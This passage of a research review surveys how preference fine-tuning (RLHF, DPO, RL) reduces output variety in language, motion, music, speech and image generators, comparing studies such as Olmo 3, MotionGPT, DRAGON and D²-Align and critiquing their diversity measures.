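Kirk and colleagues compared training stages for LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They trained a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts on about 64,000 human comparisons. Answers to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning when measured by word sequences or embeddings, but a third measure, based on contradictions between answers, didn't show this large loss. Variety across prompts also fell after RLHF, but by less. This smaller loss didn't occur when they used the reward model to choose the best of 16 outputs, so using a reward model can't be the whole cause.

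The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety in their initial tests of instruction-following models. They suspected that their measures were at fault, because the measures suit answers of about one sentence and RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts most scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that such models keep their variety.

Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both per-prompt variety and quality. This is hard to reconcile with theory, since a stronger penalty should have restored some of the variety of the supervised model, which was the reference model.

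### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each version gave 16 answers per prompt. They measured the variety of the answers using word sequences, embedding distance, contradictions and the Vendi score.

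All 13 versions come from one base model. The Think branch, which reasons before it answers, trained first on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. The Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both branches then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

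The table gives average changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed 4% of the base model's variety in the Think branch and 23% in the Instruct branch. The measure and the tasks were the same, so this difference comes from the models and their data. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. The preference data also differed, with about 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct, some of them from longer conversations or judged by a GPT model.

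The Instruct branch began with the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, so the branch's 38% loss is a partial recovery. Skobelev and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning can either increase or reduce variety. But the two branches ended with about the same variety, so the broader examples seem only to have delayed the loss.

Early narrowing might also explain why Kirk and colleagues saw no effect on instruction following. The supervised model in that comparison was trained on the outputs of a single model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so its own outputs may already have had little variety.

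The RL-Zero versions kept most of their variety without a KL penalty, but they also changed less. They solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On story prompts, a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

The measures can also give opposite results for the same stories. Between the base model and the final Think model, the word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model tells similar stories in varied words. Some of the rise in the word-sequence score may occur because base models often repeat whole sentences within an answer, which lowers their score. The judge preferred the trained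 model's stories more than 97% of the time.

Part of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, embedding distance was recalculated using only correct answers. On prompts with strict format requirements, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, developers gain less from sampling many answers and taking a majority vote. Two versions of a model each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The version whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 percentage points from voting, and the other gained 7.

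Karouzos and colleagues also turned off the Think models' reasoning. For summaries of news articles, embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, about two-thirds of the way back to the base model's 0.279. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that turning off reasoning didn't restore variety on any task. However, quality fell sharply on the same articles, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

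### Other models and machine-made labels

Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar decline in the older OLMo 2, using a measure that doesn't rely on embeddings. Their score fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned versions wrote stories that were much less varied in features such as setting, and larger tuned models usually wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

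Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts with human preference labels, then tested how well it summarised news articles. The embedding distance between summaries, a measure of their variety, was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO and 0.32 after ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one stage. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, without any preference training, gave 0.31.

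They then tried labels that involved no human choice. A larger model summarised each news article, and the training data marked its summary as preferred over the original summary. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58% to 79%, but embedding distance fell to 0.07–0.08 for all methods that train directly on a fixed dataset. The distance was higher, at 0.22 and 0.25, for two reinforcement-learning methods, which generate new outputs during training.

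About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses". The trained model copied this template from the larger teacher model, which used it 10.5% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for human writers. The win rates didn't measure repetition across articles, because the judge compared each summary only with a reference summary of the same article. The switch from Reddit posts to news in the training data may also have contributed to the loss of variety.

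### Answers a model can no longer give on request

Repeated sampling shows what a model does by default, but a user might still get a different answer by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested both the default answers and whether a user could get different ones by asking. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with two answers that each express one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, some on topics left out of training.

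With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Dierking and colleagues call this "default collapse". As training continued, the models also became worse at choosing the other side when told to. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. The models lost more of their ability to choose the other side with more training steps and with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

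In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested side. It refused to follow the instruction in only a small share of failures. Further training on recognition questions restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the new default.

Default collapse differs from a loss of variety between samples. A question counts for the trained side whenever that side's answer is more probable, so a model that favours it 51 to 49 on every question scores the same as one that favours it 99 to 1. The labels were deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models. A few like-minded annotators could produce similarly one-sided labels by accident, but the experiment used no annotators, so it can't show how often this happens.

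### When useful variety rises

A model can give varied answers and still be useless if most of them are bad. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measured variety only among answers that met a quality standard. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without error on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if they returned different results. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more varied than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning.

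Suppose one model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, and another writes 30 valid ones, of which 12 are different. The second model supplies more distinct valid programs, even though far more of its valid programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in preference-tuned models. Among valid programs alone, these models produced more duplicates, which agrees with the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3. The two studies differ more in how they define variety than in what they found.

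Their formula for programs also counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 that crashed would score 0.52 out of 1, although a user would get only one usable program.

For stories, a language model rated quality and similarity, and each pair's score was the distance between the two stories multiplied by both quality ratings. If training raised both ratings from 0.5 to 0.9 and halved the distance from 0.6 to 0.3, the score would rise from 0.15 to 0.24. In the experiment, preference-tuned models scored higher than supervised models on this combined measure but lower on distance alone.

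The combined measure suits a developer who generates many answers and discards the failures. It is less informative about a chatbot whose users each read one answer, because they may all get nearly the same good answer.

### Whether RLHF is especially to blame

The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* argues that RLHF may be no worse for variety than other kinds of fine-tuning. It compares OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, strongly favoured 97, but the RLHF model text-davinci-003 didn't. The post also compares next-token entropy on four prompts. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, and the base model's wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'.

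A commenter objected that next-token entropy misses the sameness users notice. A model whose stories all end in a wedding party may still have many possible wordings at each step. They suggested comparing whole answers with embeddings. The researcher replied that they had tried this and given up because the embeddings put similar answers far apart.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports the commenter's distinction. It measures the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of whole outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from using different measures. Some also comes from studying different models, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 behaved differently on the same prompt and measure.

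Four prompts are too few to rule out RLHF as a cause of reduced variety, and the researchers mention later evidence that GPT-4 had lower entropy after RLHF. Results from Olmo 3 better support their narrower point, since supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO in both branches.

### What large datasets leave open

Olmo 3's developers had about 200,000 preference pairs for one branch and 260,000 for the other, and Kirk and colleagues had about 64,000 human comparisons. Variety still fell, so it can fall without a shortage of pairs. But these results don't show what would happen with 2,000 pairs. The model might lose less variety because training is shorter, or more because it memorises the few examples. Comparing one training stage with the next doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the objective, the examples and the amount of training all change together. Many of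 the labels also came from machines, which tend to label more consistently than people.

The study of Reddit and news summaries came closest to testing the effect of dataset size. When Karouzos and colleagues cut the machine-labelled data to a tenth, DPO's win rate on news fell only from 78.5% to 77.1%. They reported only win rates for the smaller set, so the effect on the summaries' variety is unknown.

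## Experiments with small sets in movement, music and speech

Sheng and colleagues ran the closest test of preference fine-tuning with a few thousand human-labelled pairs. They used MotionGPT, a model that generates human movement from written descriptions and represents it as a sequence of tokens, much like text.

When Sheng and colleagues gave MotionGPT descriptions from its own training data, the two movements it generated for each were hard to tell apart. They took this as a sign that the model had overfitted before any preference training. They therefore had GPT-3.5 write similar new descriptions and generated two movements for each, raising the sampling temperature to make the outputs more varied. Six graduate students in computer science chose the movement that better matched each description and recorded how much better it was. Agreement averaged 84% on a sample of 50 pairs. Sheng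 and colleagues thought it crucial that the students had similar experience with generative models.

Of the 2,216 usable choices, the students marked 996 "much better", 607 "better", 497 "slightly better" and 116 "negligibly better" or unsure. "Much better" often meant that one movement had failed completely and the other had partly succeeded. Many of the labels therefore distinguish working movements from broken ones and reveal little about taste. Sheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which left about 2,000 usable pairs for training.

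### Better text match, less variety

Sheng and colleagues' separate reward model overfitted until its training loss reached zero, and reinforcement learning then exploited its mistakes. The movement model began choosing tokens that were very improbable under the reference model, and both the reward and the KL divergence spiked. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the spikes, but smaller spikes weren't associated with better movements.

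They recommended DPO instead. The version behind their main results uses the IPO loss, LoRA and a β of 0.1.

| Model | Text match | Per-prompt variety | Variety across prompts | Distance from real movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real movement | 0.494 | n/a | 9.463 | 0.002 |
| MotionGPT | 0.405 | 3.495 | 9.393 | 0.178 |
| After RLHF | 0.415 | 3.196 | 9.303 | 0.217 |
| After IPO with LoRA | 0.426 | 2.523 | 9.356 | 0.219 |

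Text match is the share of movements for which an automatic matching system ranks the correct description first. Both variety scores are average distances between movements. The last column compares generated movements as a group with real ones.

Training MotionGPT with IPO closed about a quarter of the gap between its movements and real ones in how well they matched the text. Variety among movements generated from the same prompt fell by 28%, while variety across prompts fell by only 0.4%. Someone who generated only one movement per prompt would probably not notice the loss.

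Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. The students skipped 37% of all pairs, typically because both movements had failed. A failed movement raises the variety score as much as an equally different successful one. Nobody has recalculated the score using only successful movements, so it isn't clear how much useful variety was lost.

Two graduate students then compared movements from the trained and original models for 50 new descriptions. On average, they preferred the trained model at every sampling temperature tested, from 1.0 to 2.0. Each comparison used only one movement from each model, so it couldn't show whether a model kept producing similar movements. The result at high temperatures suggests that a developer might recover some variety by sampling more randomly, though Sheng and colleagues didn't test this.

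### Fewer pairs, other losses and LoRA

Sheng and colleagues repeated the training with smaller shares of the data.

| Share of pairs | Text match | Per-prompt variety | Distance from real movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.422 | 2.236 | 0.252 |
| 40% | 0.420 | 2.731 | 0.212 |
| 60% | 0.417 | 2.594 | 0.233 |
| 80% | 0.421 | 2.760 | 0.204 |
| 100% | 0.426 | 2.523 | 0.219 |

With 20% of the data, or about 400 usable pairs, the model achieved four-fifths of the full gain in text match, but its output was the least varied and the furthest from real movement. The results did not improve steadily with more data. Variety was second lowest with all the pairs, and text match was lowest with 60%, which makes it less clear that scarce data caused the poor results at 20%.

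Variety stayed well below MotionGPT's original 3.495 at every size, so going from 400 pairs to 2,000 didn't solve the problem. That fits an objective that narrows outputs however many labels there are, but it isn't strong evidence for one, because even the largest set was small. The table also seems to report one training run per size, so chance could explain some of the differences. Larger sets also allowed more updates, because Sheng and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes and kept the pass with the best validation results.

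They also compared losses, and trained the model with and without LoRA.

| Training | Text match | Per-prompt variety | Distance from real movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO with LoRA | 0.426 | 2.523 | 0.219 |
| Original DPO loss | 0.418 | 2.831 | 0.254 |
| Hinge loss | 0.418 | 2.843 | 0.252 |
| KTO | 0.416 | 3.099 | 0.241 |
| IPO without LoRA | 0.394 | 3.285 | 0.276 |

The hinge loss stops falling once the margin is large enough, and KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad. IPO, which sets a finite margin to limit overfitting, gave the best text match and the least variety. KTO gave the worst match of the four losses and kept the most variety. This may be because the losses moved the model different distances from its starting point. A given β doesn't restrain IPO and DPO equally, so IPO may have improved the match and reduced variety more than DPO simply because it changed the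 model more. Measuring the KL divergence for each run would help settle this.

Without LoRA, text match fell below MotionGPT's original 0.405. The movements were more varied than with LoRA but further from real ones, so part of the extra variety probably came from bad movements. Sheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA is an important form of regularisation. However, they chose their learning rate of 0.001 in a search that led them to use LoRA, and that rate is high for training all of a model's weights. If they used the same rate without LoRA, a lower rate might have reduced the damage.

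β mattered less. Values from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference to text match, with the best results at about 0.10. The strength of the preferences mattered more: pairs marked "much better" or "better" provided most of the gains. Adding the 613 weaker preferences raised text match slightly but made the movements less realistic. Sheng and colleagues advise annotators to concentrate on pairs with a considerable visible difference.

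### Fixed pairs and newly generated movements

*SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how DPO overfits a fixed movement dataset. Such datasets usually have only one labelled group of movements per description, so training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected movements, as it does for any pair with a single label.

The rejected movements also cover only a few of the ways a movement can go wrong. A model trained to avoid one stumble may still make other common mistakes that were not in the data. Tan and colleagues regard this as the main form of overfitting in DPO on fixed movement data.

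Generating new pairs during training exposes the model's current mistakes, but good movements that the model rarely produces hardly ever enter the training data. Training can also make a good movement less likely because it was paired with a better one, since the lower-scoring movement in a pair always counts as rejected.

SoPo combines the two approaches. It takes the preferred movement from the fixed dataset and uses the current model to generate several candidates for the rejected one. A reward model scores the candidates, and the worst becomes the rejected movement if its score is below a threshold. If no candidate scores below the threshold, training concentrates on the preferred movement. On one movement model, Tan and colleagues report a 3.25% improvement in an automatic measure of distance between text and movement, compared with less than 1% for the earlier method MoDiPO. SoPo needs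 a reward model that can reliably identify bad movements. The one Sheng and colleagues trained on about 2,000 pairs overfitted too badly to do this, so a developer would probably need one trained on other data.

### Too few rankings in simulated traffic

In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) measured how the number of preferences affects the results of a model that simulates road traffic. Given one second of a real scene, the model generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, pedestrians and other road users. Tian and Goel generated 64 versions of each scene and, without human labellers, ranked them by how closely they matched what really happened, judged by collisions, speed, distance from the road's edge and two other features.

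Training on their full set, which had 16 comparisons per training scene, raised a standard realism score from 0.721 to 0.739. But with an average of half a comparison per scene, training moved the model away from its starting point and made it less realistic. At the same KL divergence, more comparisons gave better results. Even with more data, realism eventually fell as the divergence grew. Aouad and colleagues similarly concluded that for text, the safe distance from the reference model grew with the number of comparisons.

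The result with half a comparison per scene shows that too few preferences can leave a model worse than it would be with no preference training. It doesn't give a minimum number of pairs, because in a large driving dataset that ratio can still mean far more comparisons than the movement study had.

Realism also depended on the quality of the ranking. It fell to 0.710 when Tian and Goel ranked scenes only by progress along the road, and to 0.705 when they ranked them only by comfort. These rankings were plentiful and free of human disagreement, but each captured only one part of good driving.

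### Music from 2,301 ratings

In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) improved a music generator with a similarly small amount of human feedback. They had 63 people rate 1,676 clips from 1 to 5, collecting 2,301 ratings in total. Most of the clips were machine-made, but the researchers added some high-quality human recordings so that the reward model would still give useful scores as the generator improved.

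Bai and colleagues built their reward model from an existing audio encoder, CLAP, which converted each clip into a list of numbers, and a simple regression that predicted the clip's rating from those numbers. On held-out clips, predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.58. An image model trained on about 16,000 rated pictures had reached 0.61, so the existing encoder evidently made up for much of the shortage of ratings. They also adjusted every clip to the same peak volume, to stop the generator from earning higher scores just by changing the loudness.

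Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts with noise and removes it in steps. The exact probability of a finished clip isn't directly available, so the usual DPO loss can't be applied as it stands. The researchers used adapted losses that replace the log-ratio with a difference in reconstruction error:

A(x) = ‖x − f₀(xₜ)‖² − ‖x − f(xₜ)‖²

Here xₜ is the clip x with noise added, f(xₜ) is the trained model's reconstruction and f₀(xₜ) is the reference model's. A positive value means the trained model reconstructs the clip more accurately than the reference model. Training is meant to raise A for preferred clips and lower it for rejected ones. Before every update, the generator produced new clips, and the rating predictor sorted them into better and worse.

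The predictor scored the trained model's music higher than the original model's for 85.2% of prompts, but 21 listeners in a blind test preferred it only 60.2% of the time. Bai and colleagues suggest that directly maximising the predicted rating caused some overfitting. By the end of training, the clips' scores had also clustered near the top of the predictor's useful range, where it had few training examples.

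Overfitting probably explains only part of this gap. A second model was trained to match the statistics of real music, without any human ratings. The predictor scored its clips above the original model's 78.3% of the time, and listeners preferred them 61.0% of the time. This gap was 17 points, compared with 25 for the first model, even though the second model never trained on the predictor's scores. Some gap is expected, because any lead in the predictor's score counts as a preference, however small, while listeners disagree about close cases. The listeners also heard only five-second extracts. With 420 comparisons for each model, the difference between the listeners' preference rates for the first and second models, 60.2% and 61.0%, is well within chance, so the 2,301 ratings gave no measurable advantage over a reward that used no ratings.

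The variety of the clips depended on the reward. Bai and colleagues estimated the effective number of different clips among 2,185 outputs, one for each test prompt. This number fell by an average of 17.7% when they rewarded each clip separately for resembling real music, but by only 3.2% when they rewarded whole batches for it. When they rewarded variety alone, the number rose by 41% but the music got worse. Alternating between rewarding variety and rewarding predicted rating improved both. These figures measure variety across prompts, so they don't show whether repeated requests for the same music produced more similar clips.

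### Human and automatic music pairs

A larger set of human choices didn't clearly outperform automatic labels. For *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32,000 human-labelled music pairs and compared them with 32,000 pairs built automatically from the same clips. In each automatic pair, one clip scored higher than the other on text match, production quality and a measure of musical consistency. The researchers also built 90,000 automatic pairs from a larger collection.

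| Training data | Production quality | Predicted enjoyment | Text match | Distance from real music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 human pairs | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 automatic pairs | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 automatic pairs | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

Ziv and colleagues conclude that the human labels brought no advantage. But all four of their measures are automatic, and they also used two of them, production quality and text match, to help choose the automatic pairs. When each set had 32,000 pairs, the model trained on the human-labelled pairs scored better on the other two measures. The comparison would be more informative if listeners had judged the two models against each other.

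The models trained on automatic pairs also moved further from real music as a group, especially with 90,000 pairs. Narrower outputs could explain this, but so could new kinds of mistakes.

### Repetitive music from longer training

Too much optimisation can make music repetitive even when the reward model was trained on a large dataset. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a model that writes piano notes. They turned the notes into audio and used an existing Meta model's prediction of how much people would enjoy each clip as the reward.

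Fourteen listeners rated the music an average of 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale after 200 training steps with a KL penalty. It had more notes, fewer pauses and a wider range of pitch, so it hadn't become simpler. The reward model often predicted more enjoyment for this music than for recordings by professional pianists, which Jonason and colleagues treat as a sign of the reward model's limits.

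The researchers then trained for 1,000 steps and repeated the run without the KL penalty. Predicted enjoyment kept rising. To see what the music had in common, they averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces. The notes of varied pieces blur together in such an average, but after longer training distinct patterns appeared because many pieces put the same notes in the same places. The researchers describe the loss of variety as dramatic, though they show it only through these averages and give no figure for it. The successful and repetitive versions used the same reward model, so the extra training and weaker penalty caused the repetition.

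### Monotone speech and 200 pairs per round

An automatic reward can also make speech flat. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied a Korean call-centre voice. Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech, and it has no reliable automatic score. They first used reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate transcription and for speech to which a model assigns high probability. The voice became easier to transcribe but nearly monotone. A reward for resembling the target speaker made the results worse, with some recordings continuing long after the text ended.

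They then used human choices to train the model with DPO over three rounds. In each round, the current model generated new speech, people labelled 200 pairs, and the model was trained on those pairs alone. The reference model was the one from the previous round. Afterwards, 27 people cast 596 votes between pairs of recordings from nine systems, including commercial ones. The table shows the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

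| Model | Character error rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.9% | 1150 |
| Automatic rewards | 2.2% | 754 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

Shin and colleagues say that DPO restored natural variation. However, DPO started from the original model, not the monotone one, so the experiment shows only that training on human choices avoided the problem. Only the second round scored above the starting model. Its lead of 40 Elo points means it would win about 56% of direct comparisons, and with roughly 130 votes per system, a lead that small could be chance. The starting model would win about 91% of comparisons with the monotone voice, which is much stronger evidence that the automatic rewards did harm.

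The drop in the third round could also be chance. Shin and colleagues suggest that the differences within pairs shrank as the model improved, so each new pair gave less information. The moving reference may also have contributed, because the loss limited how far the model could move in a single round but not its total distance from the starting model.

### Expert recordings as preferred examples

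A developer with few human preference labels might instead use expert recordings as the preferred examples and the model's own speech as the rejected ones. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this with two speech models in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, using human recordings or the output of a stronger speech generator as the expert examples. Nobody chose between the expert and model versions, and the dataset wasn't especially small, so the experiment tests the quality of the preferred examples rather than the effect of scarce labels.

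The CosyVoice model started with a word error rate of 3.9% on a standard set of test sentences. DPO with human recordings raised it to 4.6% at β = 0.1 and to 29.8% at β = 0.01. Two other losses, which treat the preferred and rejected examples separately, lowered it to between 3.7% and 3.8% at both values. At β = 0.1, DPO also lowered the probability of every expert recording tested, by an average of about 30% per token. Razin and colleagues studied the same fall in the probability of preferred outputs in text models.

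Expert speech can also lose quality before training starts. Each recording must be converted into the student model's own speech tokens, and human recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility in the conversion. Vu and colleagues tried introducing the expert examples gradually, in two stages. In the first, each preferred example began with expert speech and continued with the model's own. The second used full expert examples and newly generated rejected ones. This recovered some of the quality lost in direct training but didn't consistently beat the starting model.

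### Why some small sets worked

Newly generated samples helped when there was a reliable way to judge them. Shin and colleagues asked people to judge each new round, and Bai and colleagues used a simple predictor built on an encoder that already represented music well. Sheng and colleagues also generated new movements during reinforcement learning, but their reward model had memorised its training pairs, and the movements' match to the text improved less than with fixed pairs. However, that run kept more variety per prompt, 3.196 against 2.523 with fixed pairs. Karouzos and colleagues saw the same pattern in news summaries.

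Clear differences within pairs helped in the movement study, and Ziv and colleagues found something similar for music. Requiring a larger score difference between the two clips improved production quality and text match more than requiring a smaller one, but it made rhythm less steady.

The preferred and rejected examples also have to differ in the quality that the developer wants to improve. Expert recordings differ from a model's own speech in many ways besides being better, and DPO can learn any of them. Tian and Goel had the same problem when they marked the real traffic scene as preferred and all generated scenes as rejected. Realism was almost unchanged at 0.720, and the trained model could tell better generated scenes from worse ones only 52% of the time, compared with 84% when it was trained on pairs made entirely of generated scenes. SoPo may have this problem too because its preferred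 and rejected movements can come from different sources, though its score threshold should at least keep good generated movements from counting as rejected.

Dropping the rejected examples doesn't solve the problem either. Supervised training on only the best generated scenes raised realism only from 0.721 to 0.723, because it also made worse scenes more probable. Ziv and colleagues found that training on only the preferred music clips lowered both production quality and predicted enjoyment.

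Limiting what training can change seems to help most when the desired change is narrow. In *FlexSpeech*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a speech generator in which one part decides how long each sound lasts and another produces the audio. To give the voice a new style, such as storytelling, they trained only the timing part, using about 100 samples. The audio part stayed fixed, so it kept what it had learned from a much larger dataset. Adjusting only the timing couldn't fix a fault in the audio itself.

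A stronger KL penalty or shorter training limits how far the whole model moves, and the effect depends on how much the setting is changed. Sheng and colleagues varied β over a fourfold range with little effect on text match, but Vu and colleagues ruined CosyVoice's speech by reducing β tenfold. The two studies used different losses, so they don't give a single safe value for β.

These comparisons mostly concern quality. Of the studies that used people's choices or ratings, the movement study most clearly measured how much outputs for the same prompt differed from one another after training. The music and call-centre models could have lost the same kind of variety without the listening tests revealing it, because listeners heard only one clip from each model at a time.

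## Experiments on images and video

Most image and video generators, like the music generator that Bai and colleagues trained, are diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise in steps. Developers have far more human preference labels for images than for music or movement, so experiments on image generators show what can go wrong even when labels are plentiful.

### How preference training works on diffusion models

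The usual version of DPO for these models, Diffusion-DPO, replaces log-ratios with differences in error, as the adapted losses for music did. The developer adds random noise to both images in a pair, and the trained model and the reference model each estimate that noise. The loss falls when the trained model's advantage over the reference model grows more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. As with text, the loss can also fall while the model gets worse on both images, if it gets worse faster on the rejected one. β multiplies errors here instead of log-probabilities, so its values are very different from those for text. For example, *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) sets β to 2,000.

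Reinforcement learning treats each step of noise removal as an action. A reward model scores the finished image, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Some methods instead calculate how small changes to the image would alter its score, then adjust the generator to raise the score.

Researchers measure per-prompt variety by comparing images two at a time. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) describes two common distances. LPIPS compares the images' features at five depths of an image-recognition network, and DreamSim uses a network trained to match human judgments of similarity. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked LPIPS distances during training and found that ordinary DPO made images for the same prompt progressively more alike. A variant that restrained some kinds of change more than others kept more variety, and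 its advantage grew as training continued.

### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "preference mode collapse" to mean a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as glossy or overexposed pictures in a single style. They trained the open image model FLUX.1-dev with three existing reinforcement-learning methods. The reward model had learned from the hundreds of thousands of human choices in HPDv2, so a shortage of labels probably did not cause the collapse.

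Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, art styles, layouts and tones, with a separate measure for each:

- For faces, a face-recognition network measures the average similarity between generated people.
- For style, the researchers find the real painting closest to each generated image. They estimate how much of a large collection the model would reach with unlimited images, relative to what real paintings reach.
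- For layout, they measure how little the positions of objects overlap between images made from the same prompt.
- For tone, they add up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

The tonal score detects uniform brightness, so a model gets a low score whether it overexposes every image or makes them all equally dark. Only the layout measure compares images for the same prompt. The other measures compare images for different prompts, so a low score on them can also mean that the model ignored its instructions.

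| Model | Reward | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (the proposed correction) | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

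Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward and lost the most variety. It lost 75% of FLUX's style coverage, 59% of its tonal spread and 31% of its layout variety. Its score on a test of whether images show the requested objects also fell, from 0.663 to 0.517. Twenty people chose which of the five models best showed the requested range of tones. They picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX 26.7%.

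The correction, D²-Align, changes the reward. The reward model scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image, bringing the score closer to human judgement. D²-Align learns a similar adjustment. It first keeps the generator fixed and searches for the shift in the prompt's embedding that gives the generator's images the highest reward. It then trains the generator on the reward computed with the shifted embedding.

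With this correction, all four variety measures ended better than FLUX's, some only slightly, and the reward still rose. People picked D²-Align's images for tonal range 33.7% of the time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the correction's effect, because D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO also ran for 20 steps and largely avoided collapse, though its reward ended below FLUX's. Steps aren't equivalent across methods, but some of the preserved variety may come from changing the model less. The search for a shift that suits the original model's images may also keep the generator close to that model, much as a KL penalty does.

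Adding a second score to the reward, for how well the image matched its prompt, was a simpler change that also helped. It cut Flow-GRPO's loss of tonal spread from 59% to 23% and made its faces about as varied as FLUX's. The change used no new preference labels, so the extent of the collapse depended heavily on what the reward measured.

Images from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 also became less varied. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that the effective number of different images fell from 79 to between 37 and 42 after training with two reinforcement-learning methods on two reward models.

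### Loss of meaning and loss of variety

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) studied where in the generation process variety disappears. They took a model that generates celebrity faces without prompts and trained it to raise an automatic aesthetic score. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.55 on a ten-point scale but reduced the effective number of different faces among 2,142 from 10.3 to 4.6.

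Not every reward caused collapse, and the effective number rose to 13.0 when the reward favoured images that compress into small files. The paper cautions that a rise above the starting value isn't necessarily good, because the model may be producing images outside its original range.

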